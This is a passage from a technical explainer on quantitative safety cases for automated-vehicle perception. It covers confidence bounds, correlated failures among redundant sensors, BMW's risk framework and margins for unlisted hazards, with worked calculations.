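A team could avoid the independence assumption by recording whole approaches and counting the dangerous sequences directly. If about 300 approaches contained no dangerous sequence, the zero-event rule would give 95% confidence that such sequences occur in fewer than 1% of approaches. Supporting the published figure of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such approaches. With a stopped car every 500 m, that is 15,000 km of city driving, far less than a team would need to measure crashes. The team would have to label the stopped cars and include many different ones, but the work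 looks feasible.

### Why several 99% bounds don't make one

The stopped-car result combines bounds on two miss rates with an interval for the share of crowded scenes, each at 99% confidence. The result is guaranteed to be a valid upper limit only if all three are correct, and the probability of that can be below 99%.

Taken at face value, each miss-rate bound has a 0.5% chance of being too low. The interval for crowded scenes has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the calculation uses both its ends. These errors need not happen together, so the chance that at least one figure is wrong can be as high as 0.5% + 0.5% + 1% = 2%, which guarantees only 98% confidence in the total. Using the true 5% risk for the crowded miss rate lowers the guaranteed confidence to about 93%.

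This reasoning uses the union bound. If the bounds have probabilities α₁, α₂, …, αₙ of being wrong, then:

P(at least one is wrong) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

The inequality holds whether or not the errors are related. To guarantee 99% confidence in the total, a team can choose stricter individual bounds whose error probabilities add up to 1%. The stopped-car calculation uses four bounds (two miss rates and the two ends of the interval), so each could have a 0.25% chance of being wrong. The exact bound on the crowded miss rate then rises to about 0.166, and the final result rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per frame, 27 times the published figure. This recalculation still assumes that frames are independent.

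The correction matters more in a full safety case. With 150 frame-level claims, each at 99% confidence, the union bound gives no guarantee, because the error probabilities add up to 150%. Even if the errors were independent, the chance that all the bounds were correct would be only 22%. Correcting for this requires a confidence of about 99.993% in each claim. If the detector makes no errors in the tests, that takes only about 2.1 times as many frames as 99% does.

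The union bound gives a minimum confidence, and the real confidence may be higher. When a total is made up of many terms of similar size, overestimates in some often offset an underestimate in another. In the stopped-car case, the other terms can offset little because one term makes up 89% of the total.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this calculation the "sum of doubts". They no longer recommend it for general use, because the doubts in a large argument add up and make the calculated confidence in the top claim very low. This objection is weaker here because the team can reduce the doubt in each bound by testing more frames.

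However, more frames don't reduce doubts about the assumptions. A team could have 99.99% confidence in every miss rate and still be wrong to assume independence. Salay and colleagues leave a systematic treatment of confidence to future work.

### Can confidence in the whole argument be calculated?

Other researchers have tried to quantify such doubts by having experts rate the evidence and assumptions, then calculating a confidence in the top claim. Some use Bayesian belief networks, which link uncertain statements through conditional probabilities. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which scores support for a claim separately from what remains unknown.

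Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the output remained plausible. For nine techniques, they found a case in which the output was implausible. The other three had no example that they could reproduce and adapt.

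Some techniques allow good evidence to hide bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway applied one of them to an argument covering 21 hazards, all with good evidence, and the top claim scored 0.801 for sufficiency. When they changed the evidence for one hazard so that it counted heavily against safety, the score fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still acceptable under the technique.

The score from the same technique depends on how analysts divide up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

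Another technique gives a similar level of confidence in safety even when there is almost no confidence that the list of hazards is complete. In its published example, confidence that the system is safe is 89.5% when confidence in the list's completeness is 85%, and falls only to 86.4% when confidence in completeness is lowered to 0.1%.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques works. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that one technique would make assessments more accurate. They conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. A precise-looking number of unknown quality may be worse than a verbal judgement, because readers may trust it more.

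Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples come from applying arithmetic to arguments that reviewers should already have rejected. In their method, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and that every claim in it is justified. If there were strong evidence against the safety of a hazard, the argument would fail this check and nobody would calculate a confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby account for doubts about the list of hazards by multiplying confidences. With 90% confidence in the handling of the listed hazards and 85% in the list itself, the result is 76.5%. If confidence in the list were 0.01%, the result would be 0.009%, but reviewers would already have rejected the argument.

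Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss the objection about dividing up hazards as contrived. The simple average of one claim at 95% and another at 50% is 72.5%. Splitting the first claim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They answer that ten smaller test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than the undivided one, and that real arguments divide naturally.

The reply about logical soundness is convincing, but reviewers must still judge whether to accept each claim, which is the most important decision. The reply also doesn't provide the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument, or whether systems with low calculated confidence have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby present their method as a supplement to review, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is needed,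 which is more defensible than using it to decide whether to deploy a vehicle.

ISCaP avoids the first two problems because it adds crash rates instead of averaging confidence. Nineteen well-controlled hazards cannot cancel out a poorly controlled one, and splitting a hazard in two leaves the total of the true rates unchanged. But ISCaP shares the weakness of the technique whose result barely changed when the hazard list was bad. ISCaP's figure of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ stays the same however much a reviewer doubts that frames are independent.

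Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that can include this doubt:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the confidence that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk if it isn't. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that misses are independent and otherwise assumes the worst case, in which a missed car stays missed. The probability of a dangerous sequence is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 0.07, or about 0.007, which is 71 times the published figure. At 99% confidence, it is still eight times the published figure. The reviewer would have to be almost 99.9% sure of independence for the doubt to add no more than the calculated risk, and the published measurements of persistent misses are far from supporting that much confidence.

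## How is risk estimated when several sensors must fail together?

The stopped-car calculation covers one lidar detector. BMW's system also has cameras and radar, which may still detect a car that the lidar misses. If the sensors fail independently, about a thousand tests can support a failure probability that would otherwise require a hundred thousand.

### Two votes out of three

Werling and colleagues explain the benefit of redundant sensors using the example of a vehicle whose camera, lidar and radar each decide separately whether a pedestrian is ahead. The vehicle brakes if at least two of them detect one, so at least two must be wrong for it to make an unnecessary emergency stop or fail to make a necessary one.

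In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. BMW's Bayesian formula turns these counts into miss probabilities of p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The vehicle fails to brake if any two sensors miss, and if the misses are independent, the probability of that is:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Each of the first three terms includes the case in which all the sensors miss, so the last term corrects for the repeated counting. To get the same estimate by testing the whole vehicle, the team would need about 100,000 encounters in which the vehicle always braked, which is about 100 times the evidence needed when the estimate uses the sensors' redundancy.

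If the car braked whenever any one sensor detected a pedestrian, the failure probability would fall much further, to p₁p₂p₃, or 6 × 10⁻⁹. But a false alarm from any one sensor would then cause an emergency stop, which is itself a hazard.

Unlike in the calculation for ten missed frames, the team can multiply Bayesian estimates here because each sensor has its own unknown miss rate. The result is a best estimate, not an upper limit. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the team could split the 5% chance of error equally among the three miss rates. This gives a limit of about 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability, roughly nine times the estimate.

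### One shared cause in 10,000 encounters

Werling and colleagues assume independence in this first analysis because the three sensors work on different physical principles. But if something such as heavy spray made two of them miss the pedestrian together once in 10,000 encounters, the failure probability would rise about tenfold, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

The test would probably not reveal this shared cause. It raises each affected sensor's miss rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and the chance that 1,000 encounters include no such joint miss is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90%. Ruling out a shared cause of this size with 95% confidence takes 30,000 encounters without a joint miss. Showing that shared causes no more than double the original estimate takes about 270,000. The team would need the same number to demonstrate the original estimate directly, at the same confidence, by testing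 the whole vehicle.

Shared causes are easy to find in practice. Werling and colleagues mention that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Suppose each misses 10% of stationary objects and no moving ones, and one encounter in 100 involves a stationary object. Each sensor then misses 0.1% of all objects, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint miss in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

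BMW accounts for shared causes of failure by estimating the miss rates separately for each scenario, so the rates for stationary objects come only from data on stationary objects. This works for causes that stay constant within a scenario. It doesn't help if some stationary vehicles are harder for both sensors to detect than others.

Using sensors that work on different physical principles also gives no protection against faults elsewhere in the processing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the vehicle combines the sensors' outputs, and calibration faults that shift the measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy.

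Some designs merge camera, radar and lidar data into one channel. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that the fields of view then overlap, but the sensing subsystems are not independent. In BMW's production system, one channel fuses data from all the sensors and handles normal driving, while separate channels for the individual sensors each calculate a safety limit. If the car violates two or more of these limits, it switches to a safe fallback path.

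### How weak must the dependence be?

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how correlated errors affect a majority vote. When errors are rare, the correlation between two sensors' errors is approximately the probability that one sensor errs given that the other has. Co-author Daniel Straub of the Technical University of Munich later co-wrote BMW's framework.

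Their main model is the beta-binomial distribution. It draws a miss probability for each encounter from a beta distribution and applies it to all the sensors, so some encounters are harder than others for every sensor. The next table uses this model for three sensors that each miss 0.2% of pedestrians, close to the average in BMW's example.

| Correlation between sensors | Probability that at least two miss | Compared with independence |
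|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 times |
| 0.01 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 45 times |
| 0.25 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 92 times |
| 0.6 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 150 times |

At a correlation of 0.6, three sensors are barely better than one. The shared cause in the pedestrian example corresponds to a correlation between 0.04 and 0.07, depending on which two sensors it affects. Berk and colleagues conclude that test drives can establish the reliability of a redundant system if the dependence is weak. Going by the table, that requires a correlation well under 0.01.

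Reliability engineers in other industries often use a simpler correction, the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures affects all the components at once. If each sensor had a miss rate of 0.2% and that share were 5%, the correction would add 10⁻⁴ to the probability that all the sensors fail together. Werling and colleagues mention such models but warn that the share is hard to estimate from rare failures.

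### BMW's framework and the partly blocked lane

BMW used its framework in the development, release and regulatory approval of its first Level 3 system. The framework models the circumstances that make several failures happen together, instead of using a single correction factor. Werling and colleagues demonstrate it on a motorway traffic jam in which a vehicle has stopped partly in the lane. The car in front steers around the stopped vehicle, and the automated car behind must detect the obstruction and brake.

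The analysis starts with a hazard scenario and a share of the risk budget. For a brief event like this one, the injury rate is a product like ISCaP's, with an extra factor for injury:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

In the example, fleet data show one such obstruction every 50 hours, a car that doesn't react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the car never reacted, there would be a death every 500 hours. The team allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, so the system may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters.

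Some scenarios don't need such a requirement. A tree falling between the automated car and the car ahead is so rare that it would cause only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour even if the system never reacted, so the team accepts the risk. In another example, automatic lane changes would require an unrealistically low failure rate, so the team drops that function from the product.

For the blocked lane, the proposed solution is again a two-out-of-three vote, and the track test gives the same counts as the pedestrian example. Its published miss rates are misprinted with a factor of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, which changes whether the vote meets the requirement. Even if the channels are independent, the correct values give a failure in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, 22 times the allowed rate. The printed values would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit.

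A count of misses leaves out late detections. BMW therefore defines safety performance variables, which measure how far a component departs from its requirement. For each sensor channel, the variable is the distance at which the channel first locates the critical corner of the stopped vehicle accurately enough. A pass/fail test at a fixed distance would count a slightly late detection as a total failure, even though the car might still stop in time or hit the stopped vehicle at low speed.

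The vote takes effect at the median of the three channels' trigger distances. If the car is travelling at speed v and starts braking at distance d with deceleration a, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(v² − 2ad). At 60 km/h and BMW's deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 20 m to stop. If it starts braking 10 m away, it hits the obstacle at 42 km/h.

The team then screens for circumstances that change these distances. The example tests four factors, each at a low and a high level: the stopped vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the automated car's speed and the rain. Changing one factor at a time and repeating each combination 20 times takes 100 trials and identifies offset and speed as important. Testing all 16 combinations six times each takes 96 trials and shows that the angle matters too.

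The results differ because Werling and colleagues generated the data from a formula in which the angle has no effect at low speed and a large one at high speed. The one-at-a-time design changes the angle only at low speed, so it misses this effect. Such factors are especially important in a redundant system, and Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak one in the model if it influences several channels, because it could make the channels fail together.

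**Connecting the variables.** A Bayesian network records which variables directly influence which others. Each variable gets a probability distribution that depends only on its direct influences, called its parents, and the joint distribution of all the variables is the product:

f(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × f(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Rain affects both detection and braking, so a model that treats the two as independent underestimates how often a short detection distance coincides with a long stopping distance. A network can account for this by making both distances depend on the same rain variable.

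Some variables are related without one clearly causing the other. In the fleet data, for example, vehicles that intrude further into the lane also tend to have a larger offset. BMW models this relationship with a copula, which is a joint distribution of the variables' percentiles. The team fits a distribution to each variable, converts each measurement into its percentile, and then fits the copula to the percentiles. The example uses a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.24 between intrusion and offset.

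A Gaussian copula can underestimate how often extreme values occur together. With a correlation of 0.24, when one variable is in its top 0.1%, the other is too only about 1% of the time. If extremes coincide more often than this in real traffic, the simulation will include too few of the worst encounters.

**Estimating the injuries.** The injury model, which researchers fit to accident data, takes as its input the sudden change in a vehicle's speed. This depends on the masses:

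change in own speed = impact speed × other vehicle's mass / combined mass

A car that hits another car of the same mass at 42 km/h changes speed by 21 km/h. If it hits a truck ten times as heavy, it changes speed by 38 km/h. The model calculates injury probabilities for the people in each vehicle and combines them into the probability that at least one person suffers an injury of the given severity.

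The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation of 100,000 encounters. For each one, the computer draws random values for the traffic variables, draws detection distances given those values, calculates the impact speed, and looks up the probability of injury. The average probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour.

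The rate for this scenario alone is about 7.5 times the whole budget, which is BMW's human baseline of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a safety factor of 2, the ratio would be about 15.

### What the simulated figure leaves out

Werling and colleagues warn that they gave up some realism, particularly in the numbers, to make their examples clear. The result therefore doesn't indicate the risk of the real Personal Pilot, but the example does show what a team can and can't learn from this kind of simulation.

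The published result has an interval of ±2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which covers only the random error from simulating a limited number of encounters. Simulating 10 million encounters instead of 100,000 would make it ten times narrower without adding any evidence about the sensors. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about how often lanes are blocked, how well the regression fits or whether the channels are independent.

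Independence is a particular concern for the detection distances. For one sensor, the measured factors explain only about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance, and the simulation treats the rest as independent noise. If part of that noise comes from something that affects two channels at once, such as the colour or shape of the stopped vehicle, the vote will be late more often than in the simulation. The framework can represent such a link with another copula, as Werling and colleagues describe doing for position and velocity errors from the same camera, but the team still needs data to establish how strong the link is.

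The simulation is more convincing as a guide to the design. The probability that two channels both miss the vehicle is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Even if every such miss caused a severe injury, these misses would account for at most a fifth of the simulated injuries. Most of the risk must therefore come from encounters in which at least two channels detect the vehicle but the car brakes too late. Plots of the simulated encounters support this conclusion. The risk depends mainly on the automated car's speed, and better control of the brakes would hardly reduce it.

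Werling and colleagues reject two remedies. Much of the delay comes from a filter that waits for consistent detections, but removing it would cause more false braking. Lowering the maximum speed of the whole system would make it unavailable too often. According to the fleet data, vehicles stop between lanes because traffic in the next lane is congested. The team therefore limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, choosing a limit that keeps the total risk within the budget. They report neither this limit nor the recalculated injury rate.

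This is a good argument for the approach, because the simulation led to a driving rule that works even if the channels share some failures. Adding up misses would have directed the team toward better detectors instead.

### Six cameras on a freight train

An earlier study of driverless freight trains relies much more heavily on independence. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates how often a train would overlook an obstacle on the track, against a threshold of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

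Gleirscher and colleagues' obstacle detector has three modules with two camera channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The train brakes unless all six channels agree that the track is clear, so an obstacle can cause harm only if all six miss it. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, in line with published results.

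Under independence, a module misses 0.04², or 0.16%, of obstacles. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded images a day, the rate for the whole detector is:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

That is almost 300 times lower than the threshold. For a single module, the same arithmetic gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, not the 6 × 10⁻⁵ printed in the paper, but the error doesn't affect the final figure.

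The estimated hazard rate depends heavily on the assumption that the cameras fail independently. If one obstacle in 10,000 is invisible to all six cameras, perhaps because it is dark and the train is running at night, the rate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 83 times the threshold. The rate stays within the threshold only if fewer than about one obstacle in 800,000 is invisible to all six.

Gleirscher and colleagues do consider shared causes. They expect at least one channel to recognise fog or snow and stop the train. They also propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a module rely on related parts of the image. If the test finds no dependence, they treat the misses as independent. But two channels can look at different parts of a dark object and both fail because it is dark, so the test result doesn't show that their misses are independent. The test also compares only the channels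 within a module, while the calculation requires the three modules to be independent of one another as well.

BMW's example relies on weaker assumptions than the train example, because its channels use three kinds of sensor and its network can include shared influences. But unlike the train, BMW's car can't brake every time one channel disagrees, so it gets less protection from the same number of channels.

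### Do camera, lidar and radar fail together?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, measured correlations between neural networks. For two networks that each fail with a small probability p and have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is approximately:

ρp + p²

If ρ is much larger than p, the first term dominates, and redundancy lowers the failure probability by a factor of only about 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.01 therefore limits the saving in test data to a factor of about 100, however good the individual networks are. In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable estimate, showing directly that perception meets a target derived from German road deaths takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but two networks with a correlation of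 0.01 would reduce it only to 37 billion.

They then trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when both learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different ones. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made hardly any difference. These results support BMW's precaution of training its three channels on separate datasets, but most of the correlation remained even with separate data.

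Penalising two networks for making the same errors reduced the correlation between their errors to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving each of five networks a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to simulate different sensors, worked better. The average correlation was about 0.25, which would reduce the amount of test data needed by a factor of only about four.

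These correlations are probably too high for a real set of sensors. The networks misclassified between 9% and 34% of the letters and photographs, and some handwritten letters are ambiguous to anyone. Five views of a digit also have much more in common than a camera image and a radar echo. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar. However, the formula still applies to those sensors, and it requires a correlation far below any they measured.

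A measured joint miss rate for the three kinds of sensor is hard to find. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, states that errors in different sensors are correlated and that the problem of measuring this dependence is not yet fully solved. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* comes closer to a measured rate, using real data from an area that five sensors cover at once. It aims to estimate each sensor's own reliability by comparing it with the others, so that a fleet can supply the data without human labels. This comparison can't reveal an object that all the sensors miss.

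Teams can look for dependence between two channels without waiting for joint misses, by comparing the distances at which the channels detect objects. These distances vary from trial to trial, so 1,000 trials are enough to estimate their correlation to within about 0.06. A clear correlation would be a warning that the channels may also miss objects together, but a low one wouldn't prove that complete misses are independent, since those may have other causes.

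Staged tests can measure joint misses directly. Suppose spray is present in one encounter in 200 and makes two sensors miss together in one of every 50 such encounters. This is the shared cause from the pedestrian example, which produces one joint miss in 10,000 encounters. Ordinary driving would need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of at least one such miss. On a test track with a spray rig, 150 trials would give the same chance, but someone must first have identified spray as a possible cause.

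## How is the margin to the threshold computed, and what must it cover?

The margin is the threshold minus the computed hazard rate. The shuttle's listed hazards added up to 12 collisions with stopped cars per 100 million kilometres, against the threshold of 10, so the margin was −2 and the case failed. Suppose the safety team improves night-time detection and the total falls to 8. The margin is now 2, but it must be large enough to cover crashes from causes nobody listed, because those count towards the threshold too.

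In ISCaP, the limits on the listed patterns and the unlisted-hazard bound must together fit within the limit for the component. Moving the listed patterns to the other side of the inequality gives:

γ(C) − [γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(n)] ≥ γ(unlisted)

The left side is the margin, and the right side is a limit that the team must support with evidence that its hazard analysis is complete. Salay and colleagues write this limit as γ_res, where "res" stands for residual.

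*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, by Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, uses the same symbol for the left side but defines it as the threshold minus the computed rate. This replaces a condition that can fail with an equation that is always true. With a threshold of 10 and a computed rate of 8, the value is 2 whether the unlisted hazards cause one collision or fifty. A large value is good under this definition but bad under ISCaP's. ISO 26262 gives residual risk a third meaning, the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures", which includes risk from the listed hazards.

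The safety case succeeds only if the margin is at least as large as the upper bound on the collision rate from unlisted hazards. A margin of 2 collisions per 100 million kilometres is enough if the shuttle's team can argue that unlisted hazards cause at most 1 over that distance. If the team can only argue for a bound of 5, the case fails even though the margin is positive.

### Frames, hours, crashes and injuries

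Engineers can subtract one rate from another only if both count the same kind of event over the same unit. ISCaP's result for the stopped car, 2.20 × 10⁻⁷, looks close to BMW's illustrative threshold of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. But the first number counts crashes per frame and the second counts severe or fatal injuries per hour. At ten frames per second:

2.20 × 10⁻⁷ × 36,000 = 0.0079 crashes per hour

That is one crash every 126 hours. A second calculation gives the same answer. At 40 km/h, with a stopped car every 500 m, the vehicle approaches 80 stopped cars an hour, and about one approach in 10,000 contains a dangerous sequence.

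The hazard rate and the threshold must also refer to the same severity of harm. If one crash in 100 caused a severe injury, the severe-injury rate would be 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 530 times the threshold. The rate would stay within the threshold only if no more than one crash in 53,000 caused a severe injury, and a rate at that limit would leave no allowance for any other hazard.

One in 100 is a guess, and it may be too high for this hazard. By the published braking rates, the shortest dangerous interruption (five frames after the tracker loses the car) ends in a collision at only about 5 km/h. A collision at 20 km/h takes about eight such frames, and so 17 misses instead of 14. With the published miss rates, the binomial formula makes 17 misses about 40 times rarer than 14. A parallel argument for these faster impacts would give about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is still almost 1,300 times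 the threshold, but the comparison is much fairer than one that treats every bump as a potential severe injury. The estimate still assumes that misses are independent.

BMW's framework avoids the problem by expressing every scenario in injuries per hour. For brief events such as the blocked lane, Werling and colleagues multiply a number of scenarios per hour by a probability of failure. For situations that last, such as following a truck, they use a different product:

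injuries per hour = share of driving time × failures per hour in the scenario × P(collision) × P(injury)

Both products have the same unit, so the team can add them. ISCaP includes only the first kind of exposure, and Salay and colleagues leave the second to future work.

For BMW's blocked lane, the subtraction is then straightforward:

1.5 × 10⁻⁷ − 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ = −9.7 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour

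Risks that the team accepts without any safety measure belong in the sum too. The falling-tree scenario, at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, uses only 0.4% of the threshold, but 250 scenarios of that size would use all of it.

Sometimes a team can't measure the event that the threshold limits, and has to compare a more frequent event instead. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes an example from ISO 21448, in which an automatic emergency braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Most unnecessary braking doesn't lead to a collision, so the comparison is conservative, but the target is harder to meet.

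### A safety case with no threshold value

Salvi and colleagues applied the stopped-car argument to a camera. They ran YOLOv5, a publicly available object detector, on the 10,000 evaluation images of BDD100K without retraining the detector. After removing images with undefined labels, they trained a set of if-then rules on 6,127 images and validated it on 2,626. The rules predict from the conditions in an image whether the detector will make a mistake.

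The rules used eight properties of each image: weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, whether it was blurry, and whether it was low in contrast. Training produced ten groups of similar images, each with a typical example that a person can inspect. These groups serve the same purpose as ISCaP's perception conditions, but an algorithm found them. The rules predicted reliable detection in eight groups. Salvi and colleagues excluded the other two from the ODD. These consisted of city streets on clear nights and on overcast days, at particular levels of brightness and contrast.

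For each remaining group, they estimated how often the detector missed a car in the vehicle's way, added an allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence, and weighted the result by the group's share of the images. The total was 0.232. They took the other two factors from the ISCaP case study:

1 × 0.232 × 0.0022 = 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame

This is about 18 crashes an hour, and some 2,300 times the result for PointPillars.

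Salvi and colleagues give no value for the threshold. They write that the user defines it and a safety expert then reviews the margin. If the expert finds the margin unacceptable, training can resume with more data. With any of the thresholds discussed earlier, the margin is about −18 crashes an hour, which is clearly unacceptable even without expert review. The missing threshold doesn't affect the experiment's main purpose, which was to describe the detector's weak spots in readable rules, but it leaves the safety case without a conclusion.

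The figure of 18 an hour may not be an upper limit. Salvi and colleagues assume that every hazardous miss leads to a crash, and they describe this assumption as conservative. However, 0.232 is a miss rate for one frame, and the formula needs the probability of a dangerous sequence during a whole approach. They keep ISCaP's figures for the tracker and the brakes but don't use a linking expression. The next table shows that probability under different assumptions, for a miss rate of 0.232 and an approach of 55 frames.

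| Assumption | Probability per approach |
|---|---|
| Independent misses, nine in a row needed | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A missed car stays missed throughout | 0.23 |
| Independent misses, any 14 needed | 0.40 |
| Any 14 needed, worst possible pattern of misses | 0.91 |

The last row follows from the average number of misses per approach, which is 55 × 0.232 = 12.8. At most 12.8/14, or 91%, of approaches can therefore contain 14 or more misses.

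The single-frame rate is therefore far too high if misses are scattered and the tracker bridges them. But ISCaP counts any 14 misses as a crash, and by that count the single-frame rate is too low. If misses are independent, ISCaP's count gives the higher rate once the detector misses more than about 20% of cars. So 18 crashes an hour may well be an overestimate, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that it is.

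The meaning of the 0.232 is also unclear. The printed formula divides the hazardous misses by all the images in a group, including those with no car ahead. In a second experiment, which used the rules as a runtime monitor, hazardous misses remained in only about 0.5% of the validation images. If both figures are shares of all images, they should be similar, but the first is 47 times the second. They would agree if the 0.232 referred only to images with a car ahead and about 2% of images had one. Otherwise, the 0.232 may include harmless misses.

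Salvi and colleagues instead compare the 0.5% share of hazardous misses with the crash rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. They expect the crash rate to limit that share, although the share is ten times as high. The comparison mixes units, because the crash rate applies to frames of driving and includes an assumed frequency of stopped cars, whereas the 0.5% depends on how many images in the collection show a car ahead.

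### Faults, safety factors and hazards that were already known

The margin must cover unlisted hazards. If the threshold applies to the whole vehicle, the margin must also cover the failures that ISCaP excludes by assumption, such as those of brakes and planning software.

BMW's simulated injury rates leave out software bugs. According to Werling and colleagues, there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability, so BMW relies on the development rules of ISO 26262 to keep bugs rare enough. Bugs are therefore missing from the sum, although the crashes they cause would count against the threshold. The sum does include hardware failures, for which the standard implies a rate of roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour for each hazard in its most demanding class. Fifteen such hazards would use up the whole 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

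BMW's safety factor could leave some room for harm that the calculation misses. With a factor of 2, everything outside the calculation could cause as many injuries as the listed hazards are allowed to before the system became worse than a human. Werling and colleagues say only that the factor is there to be on the safe side, but they acknowledge that no method they know of can claim to find every hazard. A team that relies on the factor to cover overlooked hazards should say so, and should not also use it to excuse small samples or doubtful assumptions of independence.

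The margin must also cover mistakes about hazards that are on the list. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. The entries had continued despite corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

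After May, construction closures were a known hazard. If a safety case had assigned them a low rate because of the corrective steps, the error would have been in the total for the listed hazards, and even a complete hazard list would not have prevented it. Driving into a closure is not in itself a crash, so a team that counts only crashes could miss the problem for a long time.

### A share of crashes is not a crash rate

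The US catalogue of pre-crash situations accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Salay and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for the bound on unlisted hazards, if the list of patterns covers every situation in the catalogue that a misperception could cause.

But 0.6% is a share of crashes, whereas the bound is a probability per frame. Putting 0.006 directly into the formula would allow 216 crashes an hour. To turn the share into a rate, the team has to multiply it by a crash rate. If the team uses BMW's rate for human drivers, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, and assumes that uncatalogued crashes are as severe as the rest, the result is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which most margins could easily cover.

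The 0.6% share of uncatalogued crashes describes human drivers. If engineers cut the catalogued types of crash to a tenth of the human rate and do nothing about the others, the uncatalogued share rises to almost 6%, even though those crashes are no more dangerous than before. Crashes peculiar to automated vehicles are a more serious problem, because their rate is unrelated to the 0.6%. The figure is useful for checking that the team hasn't forgotten an ordinary type of crash, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the rate of unfamiliar ones.

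### Estimating the unseen from what was seen once

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios also meets the acceptance criterion. It recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviews ways to reduce road testing and finds none that can fully replace it.

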